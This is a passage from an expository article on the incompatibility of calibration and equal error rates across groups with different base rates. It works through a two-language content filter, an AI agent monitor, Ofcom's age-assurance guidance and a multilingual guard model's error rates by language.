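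A solution therefore exists if and only if the available information permits some decision rule with equal error rates that meets both requirements in every group. With equal error rates, blocks are least reliable in the group with the lower base rate, p_low, and allowed requests are most often harmful in the group with the higher base rate, p_high. It is enough to check these two cases:

(1 − FNR)/FPR ≥ [c/(1 − c)] × [(1 − p_low)/p_low]

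(1 − FPR)/FNR > [(1 − c)/c] × [p_high/(1 − p_high)]

If a filter again has error rates of 10% in both languages, the left side of each inequality is 9. The first inequality holds for cut-offs up to 9/13, or about 0.69, and the second for cut-offs above 0.1, so a cut-off of 0.5 satisfies both. In A, the company can give blocked requests a score of 0.9 and allowed requests 0.1. In B, it can give them about 0.69 and 0.03. These scores are calibrated in both languages, and the same cut-off gives both languages equal error rates.

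With a cut-off of 0.9, the first inequality would require the filter to block harmful requests 36 times as often as harmless ones, so error rates of 10% would be too high. The condition can also have useless solutions. When c is above both base rates, the developer can score every request with its language's base rate, and the filter blocks nothing in either language. More informative features expand the set of possible solutions, which is why Reich and Vijaykumar argue that removing data can make fairness harder to achieve. The two-language filter could not get both error rates down to 10% in B, because its low bin mixes 175 harmful requests with 1,575 harmless ones.

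This result is consistent with the 2016 theorem because the scores still violate both balance conditions. In the example with 10% error rates, harmless requests have an average score of 0.18 in A and 0.09 in B, and harmful requests average 0.82 in A and 0.63 in B. Error rates depend only on how many requests fall on each side of the cut-off, whereas balance also depends on how far their scores are from it. Chouldechova's identity holds too, since a blocked request still has a 90% chance of being harmful in A and a 69% chance in B. Reich and Vijaykumar prove that a single uncertain output cannot in general satisfy both calibration and equal error rates when base rates differ. Their method avoids this conflict by using two outputs.

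The distinction affected results on the COMPAS data. Pleiss and colleagues could not equalise even one average error across groups while preserving calibration, but Reich and Vijaykumar constructed calibrated scores that, with a cut-off of 0.54, gave classifications with equal rates of both kinds of error across groups. Their procedure first finds the error rates with the lowest loss that meet this condition, then finds the most accurate calibrated scores that produce them. It uses group membership and assigns some scores at random.

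They also simulated a lender that approves people with at least about a 90% chance of paying their bills. Using the most accurate scores, the lender approved 79.5% of the people who could pay in a more educated group and 66.1% in a less educated one. Equalising only these rates brought both to 72.7% and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532. Requiring calibration as well did not increase the loss further. Removing sensitive features from the data instead lowered the approval rates to 60.3% and 51.8% and raised the loss to 0.591.

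A company that adopted this approach would have to accept that blocks are less reliable in one language than in the other. It would also have to choose a cut-off before designing the scores. In the example with 10% error rates, raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.8 would change nothing in A, but the filter would no longer block anything in B. Reich and Vijaykumar's method can protect against small changes to the cut-off by keeping scores out of an interval around its expected value, but this makes the scores less accurate and the existence condition harder to meet.

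## How large the conflict is when criteria are partly met

A written specification is more likely to let the averages in two languages differ by a few points, since it rarely needs them to be exactly equal. Whether the 2016 theorem still matters then depends on how large the unavoidable deviations from the criteria are.

### The approximate theorem

Kleinberg and colleagues prove an approximate version, Theorem 1.2, which allows each criterion to be missed by a small fraction ε, such as 0.05. In each language and each bin, the number of harmful requests may differ from the total score by up to a fraction ε. The average score of harmful requests may differ between the two languages by up to a fraction ε, and so may the average score of harmless requests. If a filter stays within these tolerances, then either the two base rates are within f(ε) of each other, or harmful requests have an average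 score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both languages, where f(ε) shrinks to zero as ε does.

The statement of the theorem does not give f. The proof uses

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4),

which is a worst-case bound. At a tolerance of 1%, f is 0.105, so the base rates must be within 10.5 points of each other or harmful requests must average at least 0.895. At a tolerance of 5%, f is about 0.32. The base rates of the two-language filter differ by only 0.30, so at that tolerance the theorem puts no limit on its errors. Nor does the theorem say which condition has to give way, or how a moderate difference in base rates combines with moderate accuracy.

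Smola and Smola derive a sharper relation. Let m_A and m_B be the base rates, and let d₁ and d₀ be the gaps (A minus B) in the average scores of harmful and harmless requests. Let E be the sum of two errors in language A: the average score of harmless requests, and the amount by which the average score of harmful requests falls short of 1. If each language's average score equals its base rate, then

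(m_A − m_B) × E = m_B × d₁ + (1 − m_B) × d₀.

For the two-language filter, the left side is 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.27 + 0.8 × 0.0675 = 0.108. The equation also holds if the two languages are swapped.

The company can use this to check a proposed tolerance quickly. If neither gap may exceed 0.05, the right side is at most 0.05, so E can be at most 0.05/0.3, or about 0.17, in each language. E is now 0.36 in A and 0.56 in B. The company would have to cut the filter's errors by more than half in A and by about 70% in B before a calibrated score could meet the tolerance.

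### The accounting identity

In January 2026, Elzayn and Goldin put all three violations into one equation. They assume only that the score is calibrated over the whole population, meaning that among all requests that score v across both languages, a share v are harmful. Such a score can still be miscalibrated within each language, because too many harmful requests in one can offset too few in the other.

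The equation contains three kinds of gap, each measured as language A minus language B:

- miscalibration at a score v, which is the gap in the share of requests scoring v that are harmful;
- imbalance on harmful requests, which is the gap in their average score;
- imbalance on harmless requests, which is the gap in theirs.

Each gap has weight s × a(1 − a), where s is the share of all requests that the gap concerns and a is the fraction of those requests in language A. Gaps therefore count most where requests are common and both languages are well represented. If a score occurs in only one language, its gap has zero weight.

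Let C be the weighted sum of miscalibration over all scores, and B the weighted sum of the two imbalances. The identity is

B + C = mean squared error × g,

where g is language A's share of all harmful requests minus its share of all harmless ones. Elzayn and Goldin call the right side the "total unfairness budget".

The proof uses the law of total covariance. If we sort requests into classes, the covariance of two quantities equals their average covariance within the classes plus the covariance between the class averages. Write Y for the outcome (1 if harmful, 0 if not), Z for the score, and G for the language (1 for A, 0 for B). Within any class, the covariance of G with another quantity is the gap between the languages' averages times a(1 − a), which is the source of the weights.

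1. Sort the requests by score. The average covariance of Y and G within the classes is C. Calibration makes the average outcome in each class equal to its score, so the remaining part is the covariance of Z and G. Hence Cov(Y, G) = C + Cov(Z, G).
2. Sort the requests by outcome. The average covariance of Z and G within the two classes is B. The part between the classes is Var(Y) × D × g, where D is the average score of all harmful requests minus that of all harmless ones.
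3. Since Y takes only two values, Cov(Y, G) = Var(Y) × g. Combining this with the first two steps gives B + C = Var(Y) × (1 − D) × g.
4. Var(Y) × D is the covariance of Y and Z, which for a calibrated score equals Var(Z). The mean squared error of a calibrated score is Var(Y) − Var(Z), so Var(Y) × (1 − D) is the mean squared error.

The original theorem follows from this identity. If a score is calibrated in both languages and balanced on harmful and harmless requests, the left side of the identity is zero. Then either the mean squared error is zero, which means prediction is perfect, or language A accounts for the same share of all harmful requests as of all harmless ones, which means the two languages have equal base rates. Pleiss and colleagues had already described how the two imbalances are related when calibration within groups holds exactly. The identity also covers scores that are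 not exactly calibrated.

### The identity in the two-language filter

Requests that score 0.9 are harmful nine times in ten, so their average squared error is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. It is also 0.09 for requests that score 0.1. Language A has 1,000 of the 1,400 harmful requests, or 71.4%, and 1,000 of the 2,600 harmless ones, or 38.5%. The right side of the identity is therefore 0.09 × (0.714 − 0.385) = 0.0297.

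| | Gap, A minus B | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | 0 at both scores | (any) | 0 |
| Imbalance on harmful requests | 0.27 | 0.0714 | 0.0193 |
| Imbalance on harmless requests | 0.0675 | 0.1538 | 0.0104 |
| Total | | | 0.0297 |

The weight for harmful requests is 0.35 × 0.714 × 0.286, where 0.35 is their share of all requests. The weight for harmless requests is more than twice as large. These weights depend on how common each kind of request is and how it divides between the languages, not on how much damage an error does. The contributions therefore don't rank problems by importance for a company that worries more about missed harmful requests than about false alarms.

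### Accuracy and the size of the violations

For a given set of requests, g is fixed, so the total violation depends only on the mean squared error. If the company adjusts the filter without changing that error, and the score stays calibrated overall, the change can only move the violation from one criterion to another. Halving the mean squared error halves the total.

An adjustment that lowers accuracy raises the total. If the company gave every request a score of 0.35, the overall share of harmful requests, both balance conditions would hold, but the mean squared error would rise to 0.2275 and the total to 0.075. The whole total would come from miscalibration, because requests scored 0.35 would have a 50% chance of being harmful in A and a 20% chance in B.

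Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements in yes-or-no prediction. This is true of the total gap, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. If both languages had a base rate of 50%, and the filter scored language A as it does now but gave every request in B 0.5, harmful requests would average 0.32 more in A than in B, and harmless requests 0.32 less. Users of B would be worse protected and under more suspicion, yet the total would be zero. The company could close both gaps by giving every request in A a score of 0.5 as well, but that would make the filter less accurate without helping anyone.

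The total is the minimum for the sum of the weighted gaps' sizes, ignoring their signs. That sum can be much larger than the total when positive and negative gaps offset each other. In the two-language filter, all the gaps have the same sign, so the two sums are equal. Elzayn and Goldin do not claim that offsetting gaps are ethically acceptable. They suggest that a regulator who cares about the largest gap, or about the sum of the gaps' sizes, could minimise that quantity subject to the identity.

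The identity also applies to decisions. Elzayn and Goldin give every blocked request a score equal to the share of all blocked requests that are harmful, and treat allowed requests the same way. Miscalibration then becomes a gap in positive predictive value, or in the share of allowed requests that are harmful. The imbalances become gaps in error rates, multiplied by the difference between the two scores. In the two-language filter that difference is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so a gap of 33.75 percentage points in false negative rates gives the table's imbalance of 0.27. Accuracy here still means the mean squared error of these scores, which can rank filters differently from the share of correct decisions.

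### Experiments on benchmark data

Elzayn and Goldin tested the identity on four public datasets: COMPAS, with black and white defendants as the groups; a census dataset on income, with women and men; and datasets on German loans and Portuguese bank marketing, with groups defined by age. They trained logistic regressions, decision trees, random forests and gradient-boosted trees on a growing number of features, excluding group membership, and recalibrated every model over the whole population. On all four datasets, the measured sum of violations closely followed the predicted line and moved towards zero as accuracy improved. As the number of features grew, each criterion's share of the sum changed, and some gaps changed sign.

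The experiment shows that the identity holds closely in datasets of ordinary size, despite sampling error and the sorting of continuous scores into 20 bins. The close fit is not independent evidence for the identity, because the identity is a theorem. In deployment, a greater risk than sampling error or binning is that calibration over the whole population, which developers often impose after training, fails when the mix of requests changes.

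A second experiment is more informative because the identity does not determine how existing fairness methods affect accuracy. Elzayn and Goldin ran methods from two widely used software libraries, FairLearn and AI Fairness 360. Methods that reduced one violation tended to increase another. They also tended to lower accuracy, which raised the total. The same happened when Elzayn and Goldin penalised a logistic regression for imbalance. As the penalty grew, imbalance fell, while miscalibration and the total rose. In some datasets, a penalty on the positive class alone also reduced imbalance on the negative class, but in COMPAS it raised that imbalance until its sign flipped.

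### Small tolerances

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic, arguing in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners seldom need exact equality. They took Chouldechova's equation for yes-or-no decisions and let the false positive rate, false negative rate and positive predictive value each differ between two groups by up to a chosen tolerance. They then rounded every rate to a whole percentage and used a solver to count the combinations that satisfy the equation in both groups.

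With no tolerance, there were 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates; a tolerance of ten points raised the number to 199,314. At five points, many combinations remained when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%. The count also rose with the positive predictive values, from 7,554 when they were below 25% to 10,007 when they were at least 75%. This agrees with the accounting identity, in which a more accurate score leaves a smaller total violation to divide among the criteria.

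Bell and colleagues call each combination a feasible model, but it is only a set of arithmetically possible rates. They also derive a formula for a variant that compares overall accuracy instead of positive predictive value. If the tolerance is t and the base rates differ by h, where h is at least 2t, the feasible share of all pairs of error rates is 4t/h − 4t²/h². With a tolerance of 0.05 and the two-language filter's base-rate difference of 0.3, this share is 56%. Many of those pairs describe filters that misclassify most of their inputs.

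A tolerance in percentage points can also permit a large relative difference. Consider a more accurate filter that blocks 90% of harmful requests in both languages, and also blocks 48 of the 1,000 harmless requests in A and 40 of the 1,600 in B. Its positive predictive values are 94.9% and 90%, and its false positive rates are 4.8% and 2.5%. Every gap is under five points, although the base rates differ by 30 points. But the filter is nearly twice as likely to block a harmless request in A as in B, which is about the ratio that ProPublica objected to in COMPAS.

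Bell and colleagues recognised this problem and used ratios in their experiments on real data. Each rate in one group had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the rate in a reference group. The five datasets covered Ukrainian school examinations, Portuguese students, Taiwanese loans, diabetes in Bangladesh and the American Community Survey. They provided 16 outcomes to predict and 32 pairings of an outcome with an attribute such as sex or race. For each pairing, a solver searched for a list of flagged cases that kept all three ratios within this range when 30% of the cases on the list were errors, without lowering the positive predictive value any further. It tried lists of different lengths, since many agencies can act on only a fixed number of cases.

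Only three of the 32 pairings had no solution at any list length, and the size of the difference in base rates did not fully predict which ones. For long commutes by race, the base rates differed by up to 20.6 percentage points, yet solutions existed for lists covering 5% to 55% of cases. For one result in the Ukrainian language examination, no list worked, although the base rates for girls and boys differed by only 6.4 points. Those rates were 4.3% and 10.7%, so one was two and a half times the other. Chouldechova's equation uses odds, and when positive instances are rare, a small difference in percentage points can be a large relative difference in odds.

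From this work, Bell and colleagues suggest that a margin of five points can be enough when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes by 20, though they are unsure how well those figures generalise. Their solver also knew the true outcome of every case when it chose the list. A real filter has only its features, and these may not distinguish the cases well enough to reproduce the list. The experiments therefore establish that the criteria leave room for a solution, not that a developer can train a model that reaches it, and Bell and colleagues leave that problem open. (A specification that merely caps each error, without asking for equality, needs a different analysis.)

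### Graded outcomes

So far every request has been either harmful or harmless. A company might instead rate severity from 0 to 1 and have the filter predict it. Calibration then means that requests with a predicted severity of 0.75 have an average severity of 0.75 in each language. Balance means that requests of equal severity receive the same average prediction in each language.

Elzayn and Goldin's general identity covers this case. Its left side is still the sum of the weighted miscalibration and imbalance. Its right side is now the covariance, across levels of severity, between language A's share of requests and the average amount by which the filter underestimates severity. With two outcomes, this covariance is zero only if A's share is the same at both or the filter makes no errors, but with many levels it can also be zero because errors at some levels cancel errors at others.

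They give an example in which an imperfect filter is both calibrated and balanced, even though average severity differs between languages. Severity is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The filter detects only whether a request's severity is above one half, so it predicts 0.75 for the severe half and 0.25 for the mild half. Language A accounts for 90% of the severe requests and 10% of the mild ones, but within each half severity has no relation to language. Average severity is therefore 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. The predictions are calibrated because severe requests average 0.75 in both languages and mild ones average 0.25. They are also balanced because requests of equal severity always receive the same prediction.

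This works because the languages differ only in whether a request is in the severe half, and the filter makes no mistakes about that. Elzayn and Goldin's general conditions for such cases similarly require that language add no information about severity once we know the features the filter uses, and none about those features once we know the severity. The wording of a request reveals its language, so a filter that reads text would have to rely on features that don't reveal it.

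Under two often plausible assumptions, calibration and balance at every level can again hold together only if severity is unrelated to language or prediction is perfect. The first assumption is that language A's share of requests only rises, or only falls, as severity increases. The second is that the average prediction never changes by more than severity does, as we would expect from a cautious model whose predictions stay closer to the mean than the true values do. The example violates the second assumption because its prediction jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 at a severity of one half.

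Improving accuracy is also a less reliable remedy when outcomes are graded. The total depends on the filter's average error at each level of severity, not on how much its predictions vary within a level. Reducing that variation lowers the mean squared error but leaves the total unchanged, and some other improvements in accuracy can increase it. Accuracy still limits the total, which cannot exceed the root mean squared error times the standard deviation of A's share across levels of severity.

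A company that predicts severity may still have to decide which requests count as harmful, in which case the original theorem applies again. Suppose the company in the example counts every request with a severity above 0.6 as harmful. Then none of the mild half and 80% of the severe half are harmful, so the calibrated risk scores are 0 and 0.8. Harmful requests score 0.8 in both languages, but harmless requests average 0.51 in A and 0.02 in B.

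## Which safety specifications the theorem applies to

A developer can usually tell from a specification's wording, and a rough idea of the base rates, whether the theorem rules it out. It does if all of these statements are true:

- Each case has one yes-or-no truth, such as whether a request is harmful.
- The system gives a score or a decision about that truth.
- The specification compares at least two groups, and their base rates differ.
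- The score or decision must mean the same thing in every group.
- Errors must be equal across groups, for positive instances and for negative ones.

When base rates differ between groups, only perfect prediction can meet a specification that requires an output to mean the same thing in every group and to have balanced errors across groups. For a score, meaning the same thing is calibration within groups. For a decision, it is equal predictive values for both flagged and unflagged cases. If the specification covers only flagged cases, a filter that never blocks a harmless request can also comply, even if it misses some harmful ones. The theorem applies only when both requirements concern the same output, because Reich and Vijaykumar's calibrated scores can lead to decisions with equal error rates.

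If any of the statements is false, the theorem does not rule out the specification, though the specification may be unachievable for other reasons.

Specifications seldom use the words "calibration" and "balance". Elzayn and Goldin give the names common in the research literature: "sufficiency", which covers calibration within groups and predictive parity (equal positive predictive value), and "separation", which covers equalised odds and error-rate balance. A specification that takes one demand from each family needs checking against the theorem. The demands can also appear as ordinary questions. For example, Kleinberg and colleagues ask whether an advertising system is as likely to show a football advertisement to a woman who wants to see it as to a man who does, which is a demand for balance for the positive class.

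Base rates depend on where a system runs, and a specification rarely includes them. A specification that can be met on one platform may therefore be impossible to meet on another.

### Three systems

The two-language filter scores whether requests are harmful, and the base rate of harmful requests differs between the languages. The theorem applies if the company promises moderators calibrated scores and promises users equal errors across languages on both harmless and harmful requests, but not if it makes only one of these promises.

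Harm labels often don't start out as yes or no. One of the seven benchmarks that Hu combined had toxicity ratings from 1 to 5. Hu counted 4 and 5 as harmful and 1 and 2 as harmless, and left out the items rated 3. This gave each remaining item a yes-or-no label, but a different cutoff would have produced a different base rate. Hu's benchmark measures false alarms, misses and calibration but does not require any of them to be equal across groups, so the theorem does not limit how well a model can do on it. Because each of the seven parts is balanced between harmful and harmless items, a company that treated the parts as groups might find its criteria compatible in testing and discover the conflict only in deployment.

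The second system is a monitor for AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, for example by editing files or sending emails. The monitor gives each action a probability of being harmful, and the groups are deployment settings such as software development and customer service. The specification first has to define whether a case is a single action or a whole task. Deleting a log file may be harmless by itself but harmful as the last step of a theft, so a monitor calibrated for single actions may not be calibrated for whole tasks. If the monitor only ranks actions by how suspicious they are, calibration doesn't apply until the developer converts its scores to probabilities.

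A developer might want a monitor's scores to mean the same thing in every setting, since one team of reviewers may handle all the alerts. The case for equal errors is weaker for settings than for languages, because people who write in different languages can complain if a filter treats them unequally. If a missed action would do more damage in one setting, the developer should want a lower miss rate there. Limiting misses in each setting expresses this better than requiring equal errors, and the theorem does not rule it out. If the developer promises both calibrated scores and equal errors in settings with different base rates, the theorem applies to the monitor as it does to the language filter.

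A system that estimates whether a user is a minor has a clearer correct answer than either of these, because the user's date of birth determines the answer. An age limit also makes the outcome yes-or-no, which matters because Elzayn and Goldin showed that the impossibility need not extend to graded outcomes, such as age itself. The groups might be women and men, or people with different skin tones. On a service that is popular with teenage girls but not with teenage boys, the share of minors differs by sex.

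The age limit also determines which evidence is relevant. The UK government plans to ban under-16s from ten of the largest social media platforms from March 2027. The communications regulator, Ofcom, examined suitable checks in its *Rapid assessment of highly effective age assurance at 16* (2026). According to Stanciuc's *UK social media ban* (2026), Ofcom left out credit card, mobile network and email checks, which work for adults, because each can prove only that a user is at least 18, while the ban depends on whether a user is at least 16. Moving the limit from 18 to 16 also changes the base rate in every group, because 16- and 17-year-olds no longer count as too young.

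### Ofcom's guidance on age checks

Britain already has a published specification with several criteria for such systems. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance* (2025) is for online services that must keep children away from harmful content. "Age assurance" is the general term for checking or estimating someone's age. An age check should meet four criteria:

- technical accuracy, or how well it determines age in laboratory tests;
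- robustness, or how well it does so in actual use;
- reliability, meaning that its results are reproducible and rest on trustworthy evidence;
- fairness, or how far it "avoids or minimises bias and discriminatory outcomes".

Only the fairness criterion compares groups. Ofcom expects services that use machine learning to monitor "outcome / error parity" across characteristics such as race and sex. Error parity, which can indicate that a method is fair, means that the method "produces equal numbers of errors for different groups". Outcome parity applies the same idea to positive or negative results. Services should be satisfied that the results show no "significant bias".

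The theorem does not apply to the guidance. The guidance concerns a decision about a yes-or-no fact, in groups whose base rates can differ, and it encourages similar errors across groups. But none of its four criteria requires people with the same result to be equally likely to be children in every group. A service could report equal error rates without failing any of the criteria, even if children made up a larger share of the people accepted in one group than in another.

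The wording on errors is also less precise than the theorem's. Taken literally, equal numbers of errors would require a much lower error rate in a large group than in a small one, so Ofcom presumably means equal rates. The definition also doesn't distinguish between accepting children as adults and turning adults away. A method could have the same total error rate in two groups even if most of its errors in one group were admitting children and most in the other were excluding adults.

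A service that tried to achieve both exact outcome parity and equal rates of both errors would face a different conflict, between statistical parity and balance. Where the share of children differs between groups, only a check that can't tell children from adults could satisfy both. Ofcom avoids this conflict by asking services to "consider and monitor" the two kinds of parity. A stricter regulator that required both exactly would have written an impossible specification, even without mentioning calibration.

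Ofcom's other advice is about making errors rare. Services that estimate age from faces should use a challenge age. If tests show that a method might misjudge a 17-year-old by seven years, the service can set the challenge age at 25 and send everyone who appears younger to a second, more accurate check. Few children then pass as adults, and adults who look young can still get access through the second check. If the method tends to underestimate age in one ethnic group, adults in that group will still face the second check more often.

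For the fairness criterion, sixteen of the services analysed in Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) referred to testing across demographic groups, but only two reported accuracy by group, with measures such as the true positive rate for each gender or skin tone. Ofcom was concerned that several services relied on their suppliers' tests without seeing the underlying data.

One provider found differences in precision between demographic groups and treated them as a reason to retrain its model. Precision normally means positive predictive value. If the provider used that measure, different base rates could have caused the gap even if the model's error rates were equal across groups, as in Berk and colleagues' example of women and men on parole. Retraining to close such a gap could make the error rates less equal. A provider should therefore compare base rates before deciding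 that a gap in precision is a defect.

*Measurement of Age Assurance Technologies* (Allen, McColl and colleagues, 2022), written for the UK's data protection regulator, lists measures that come much closer to triggering the theorem. It counts a person over the age limit as a positive, so a false positive is a child whom the check accepts. For yes-or-no checks, Allen, McColl and colleagues recommend publishing the true positive rate, false positive rate and positive predictive value together, because they consider it inadequate to give only the false positive rate, as is common. They also want providers to publish how positive predictive value compares across characteristics such as gender and skin tone, and to state every system's outcome error parity, which compares errors across the same groups.

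If a regulator required all these figures to be equal across groups with different base rates, a useful check could comply only by never accepting a child. But Allen and colleagues ask providers to state the figures, which they can do even if the figures are unequal. A follow-up study published by the DRCF, a forum of British digital regulators, also places predictive value and outcome error parity in "transparency statements". Disclosing measures that cannot all be equal is sensible, because readers can see which criterion a provider has given up. Allen and colleagues also recommend that the regulator publish tolerances. Whether the theorem mattered would then depend on the form of those tolerances.

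### Caps and equality

A tolerance can limit the gap between groups or cap the errors in each group separately. A limit on the gap is a relaxed demand for equality, so the approximate results apply to it. A cap is a different kind of requirement because it does not compare the groups.

Suppose the company improves the two-language filter in language B. In that language, 400 requests now score 0.9, and 360 of them are harmful. Another 1,600 score 0.025, and 40 of them are harmful. The scores are still calibrated. The company still blocks every request that scores 0.9 and changes nothing in language A.

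| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 90% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 10% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 2.5% |

Now suppose the specification caps both error rates at 10% in each language. The filter meets the caps and is calibrated in both languages, even though the base rates differ and it makes mistakes. This is consistent with the theorem because the errors are still unequal between the languages. Harmless requests have an average score of 0.18 in A and about 0.05 in B, and the filter is four times as likely to block them in A as in B. That ratio follows from Chouldechova's identity because the odds that a request is harmful are four times as high in A.

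An improvement in only one group can break a demand for equality, but not a cap. If the company halved the share of harmful requests that the filter misses in B, it would still meet every cap, but the two false negative rates would no longer be equal. A company can even meet a demand for equality by making its filter worse. If the company blocked another 120 harmless requests in B, both error rates would be 10% in both languages. Nobody in A would be better off, and the share of B's blocks that were correct would fall from 90% to 69%.

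Phrases such as "no worse than" fall between the two. The improved filter's error rates are no worse in B than in A, so the company could promise that. It could not promise that they are no worse in A than in B while also keeping the positive predictive value at exactly 90% in both languages. To meet the error-rate promise, the filter would have to block at least 900 of A's 1,000 harmful requests and at most 25 of its 1,000 harmless ones, so at least 97% of its blocks in A would be correct. If the specification instead asked for a positive predictive value of at least 90%, the requirements would no longer conflict, and the company would only need a better filter for A.

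Caps can be hard to meet. The original filter would have failed this specification because it missed 43.75% of harmful requests in B. But a developer whose filter fails a cap can meet it by improving the filter, without making it perfect. However, caps, like tolerances in percentage points, allow large relative differences, such as the fourfold gap in false positive rates here.

A standard can contain both kinds of requirement. IEEE 2089.1, an international standard for age checks, sets accuracy thresholds, such as the share of age estimates that must fall within a year of the true age. It also covers outcome error parity across protected groups, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *The Evolution of Age Assurance Standards*. A reader applying the theorem to such a document has to check each requirement separately, because a word like "accuracy" or "fairness" may refer to either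 a cap or a comparison.

### Lists of broad qualities

Much writing on AI safety states its aims in more general terms, such as the common summary that an AI assistant should be "helpful, harmless and honest". These are three different qualities of a response, and they don't involve a score for a single yes-or-no fact, groups, or a requirement that anything be equal between groups. The theorem therefore gives us no reason to think that the three aims conflict or that they are compatible.

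Avoiding harm and being helpful can conflict in practice. An assistant that refuses to explain how to make a poison avoids harm but does not help the person who asked. This conflict does not come from base rates. Perfect prediction removes the conflict in the theorem, but a developer whose assistant could tell perfectly which requests were dangerous would still have to choose how it should respond to them. Other theorems do cover conflicts between such broad objectives, but they need their own assumptions.

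The same applies to lists such as accuracy, robustness, privacy and transparency. The ISO/IEC standard *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025) groups the characteristics of age checks under function, performance, privacy, security and acceptability. Outcome error parity is one of many performance measures. Citing the theorem to argue that no system could have all these characteristics would misuse it.

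Such lists can still involve real trade-offs, which depend on the technology. Ofcom gives the example of a check that is reliable but not robust, because it produces very consistent results but is easy for children to circumvent. Better engineering might fix that. On privacy, Ofcom's *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) says that services must comply with both online safety and data protection law, and that this "should not be considered a trade-off". For example, in one method in the guidance, a bank confirms, with the user's consent, whether the user is over 18 without passing on the date of birth. The theorem has no bearing on whether every service can find a check that is accurate and private enough, which is a practical question.

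The theorem can apply to a broad quality such as honesty once someone decides how to measure it. Suppose a company defines honesty as stating the right level of confidence, and has its assistant give each answer a probability of being correct. The truth is whether the answer is correct, the score is the stated probability, and the base rate is the share of answers that are correct. The company might require these probabilities to be calibrated in every language. It might also require the average probability given to correct answers to be the same in every language, and likewise for incorrect answers. If the assistant is right more often in one language than in another, it can meet all these requirements only by giving every correct answer a probability of 1 and every incorrect answer a probability of 0.

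## Base rates in deployed AI systems

All of these conflicts depend on groups having different base rates, meaning different shares of positive instances. Equal base rates are the first of the theorem's two exceptions, but this exception guarantees less than it seems to, and AI systems rarely satisfy it.

### What equal base rates guarantee

When base rates are equal, the only score guaranteed to meet all three conditions is the one that gives every request the common base rate. Kleinberg and colleagues considered more useful scores in the last technical section of their 2016 paper.

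Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan judge a score by its loss, which increases by v for each harmless request with score v and by 1 − v for each harmful one. With equal base rates, both languages are on the same line in the proof, so if harmful requests have the same average score in both, harmless requests do too. If the calibrated score with the lowest loss is unbalanced, the developer therefore has only one gap to close.

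The developer can close the gap by choosing at random between two calibrated rules for each request. If one informative rule gives harmful requests a higher average score in A and another gives them a higher average score in B, some mixture of the two makes the averages equal. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that an informative score meeting all three conditions exists only if the developer can find one rule of each kind, or a single informative rule whose averages are already equal.

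For example, suppose that half the requests in each of two languages, A and B, are harmful. The filter can sort A's requests into halves that are 90% and 10% harmful, but B's only into halves that are 70% and 30% harmful. If it uses these percentages as scores, harmful requests average 0.82 in A and 0.58 in B. If it instead uses the percentages for a random quarter of A's requests and gives the rest a score of 0.5, A's average falls to 0.58, the same as B's. The scores are still informative and meet all three conditions, but the average loss per request in A rises from 0.18 to 0.42, with no gain in B. If the filter could learn nothing about harm in B, it could meet all three conditions only by giving every request in both languages a score of 0.5.

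Without random choices, even deciding whether an informative solution exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. The proof starts from the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. Each number becomes two kinds of request with nearly the same risk, and putting both in one bin corresponds to choosing that number. The averages match only if the chosen numbers add up to exactly the target, so a company that accepts a small gap between the averages does not face quite this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm exists for rules that may split requests at random.

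### Training and test data

The proportions in a dataset may reveal little about users. One example is the multilingual filter described in *HaloGuard 1.0*, which its developers released in July 2026. The table shows what share of the filter's training data is harmful in each language group, and the error rates of the smaller of its two models on a separate benchmark.

| Language group | Harmful share of training data | False positive rate | False negative rate |
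|---|---|---|---|
| English | 45.4% | 22.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 25.4% | 22.5% | 1.4% |
| Indic | 28.7% | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Arabic-script | 27.7% | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| European and Semitic | 26.7% | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 30.1% | 62.7% | 8.7% |
| Low-resource African | 36.1% | – | – |

The training shares reflect how the dataset was built, so they are not deployment base rates. Language models wrote and translated the prompts. The developers aimed for a pool in which 35% of prompts were harmful, and they capped the number from each language. They typically lost 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in a language because the translating models refused to handle them. The 28.7% share for Indic languages therefore does not measure how often people who write in Hindi ask a chatbot for help with a crime.

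The error rates come from a 17-language benchmark made up largely of translations of the same English prompts. Its base rates should therefore be similar across languages, which brings the test close to the theorem's exception for equal base rates. Yet the model wrongly flagged 16% of harmless prompts in the European and Semitic group and 69% in the Indic group. Equal base rates make balanced errors possible but do not guarantee them in an existing filter. The larger model had the same weakness, with false positive rates of 61% for Indic and 53% for Southeast Asian languages. These two groups probably represent one language each, since Hindi and Thai are the only Indic and Southeast Asian languages in the benchmark.

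The developers attribute the filter's weaker performance on these two groups partly to the small share of harmful examples in each group's training data. But that share was even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, and the filter performed much better on those languages.

### Labels and policies

A base rate also depends on who decides what counts as harmful. HaloGuard's developers reviewed 1,420 cases in which their filter disagreed with the labels in English benchmarks. Under their own policy, they judged the label wrong in 731 (51.5%). Most of the rejected labels had marked a harmless prompt as harmful, such as a request for a joke about men or a plan for world domination. Correcting such labels lowers the benchmark's base rate, and it also cut the smaller model's false negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%. Because the developers reviewed only disagreements, they could not find labelling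 errors that had counted in the filter's favour.

Some differences come from policy, not mistakes. HaloGuard is meant to detect requests for harmful help, so its developers consider a bare insult harmless, while a benchmark for toxic language would count it as a positive. Policies also change between versions of the same product. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports a test of three versions of a guard model on 669,280 prompts that ask for misinformation. The two older versions typically flagged under 10% of the prompts, and the newest flagged far more, mainly because it had a new category for defamation. These figures are the shares of prompts flagged, not true base rates, but a company that adopted the newer policy would also count more of its traffic as harmful.

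### Tests and actual use
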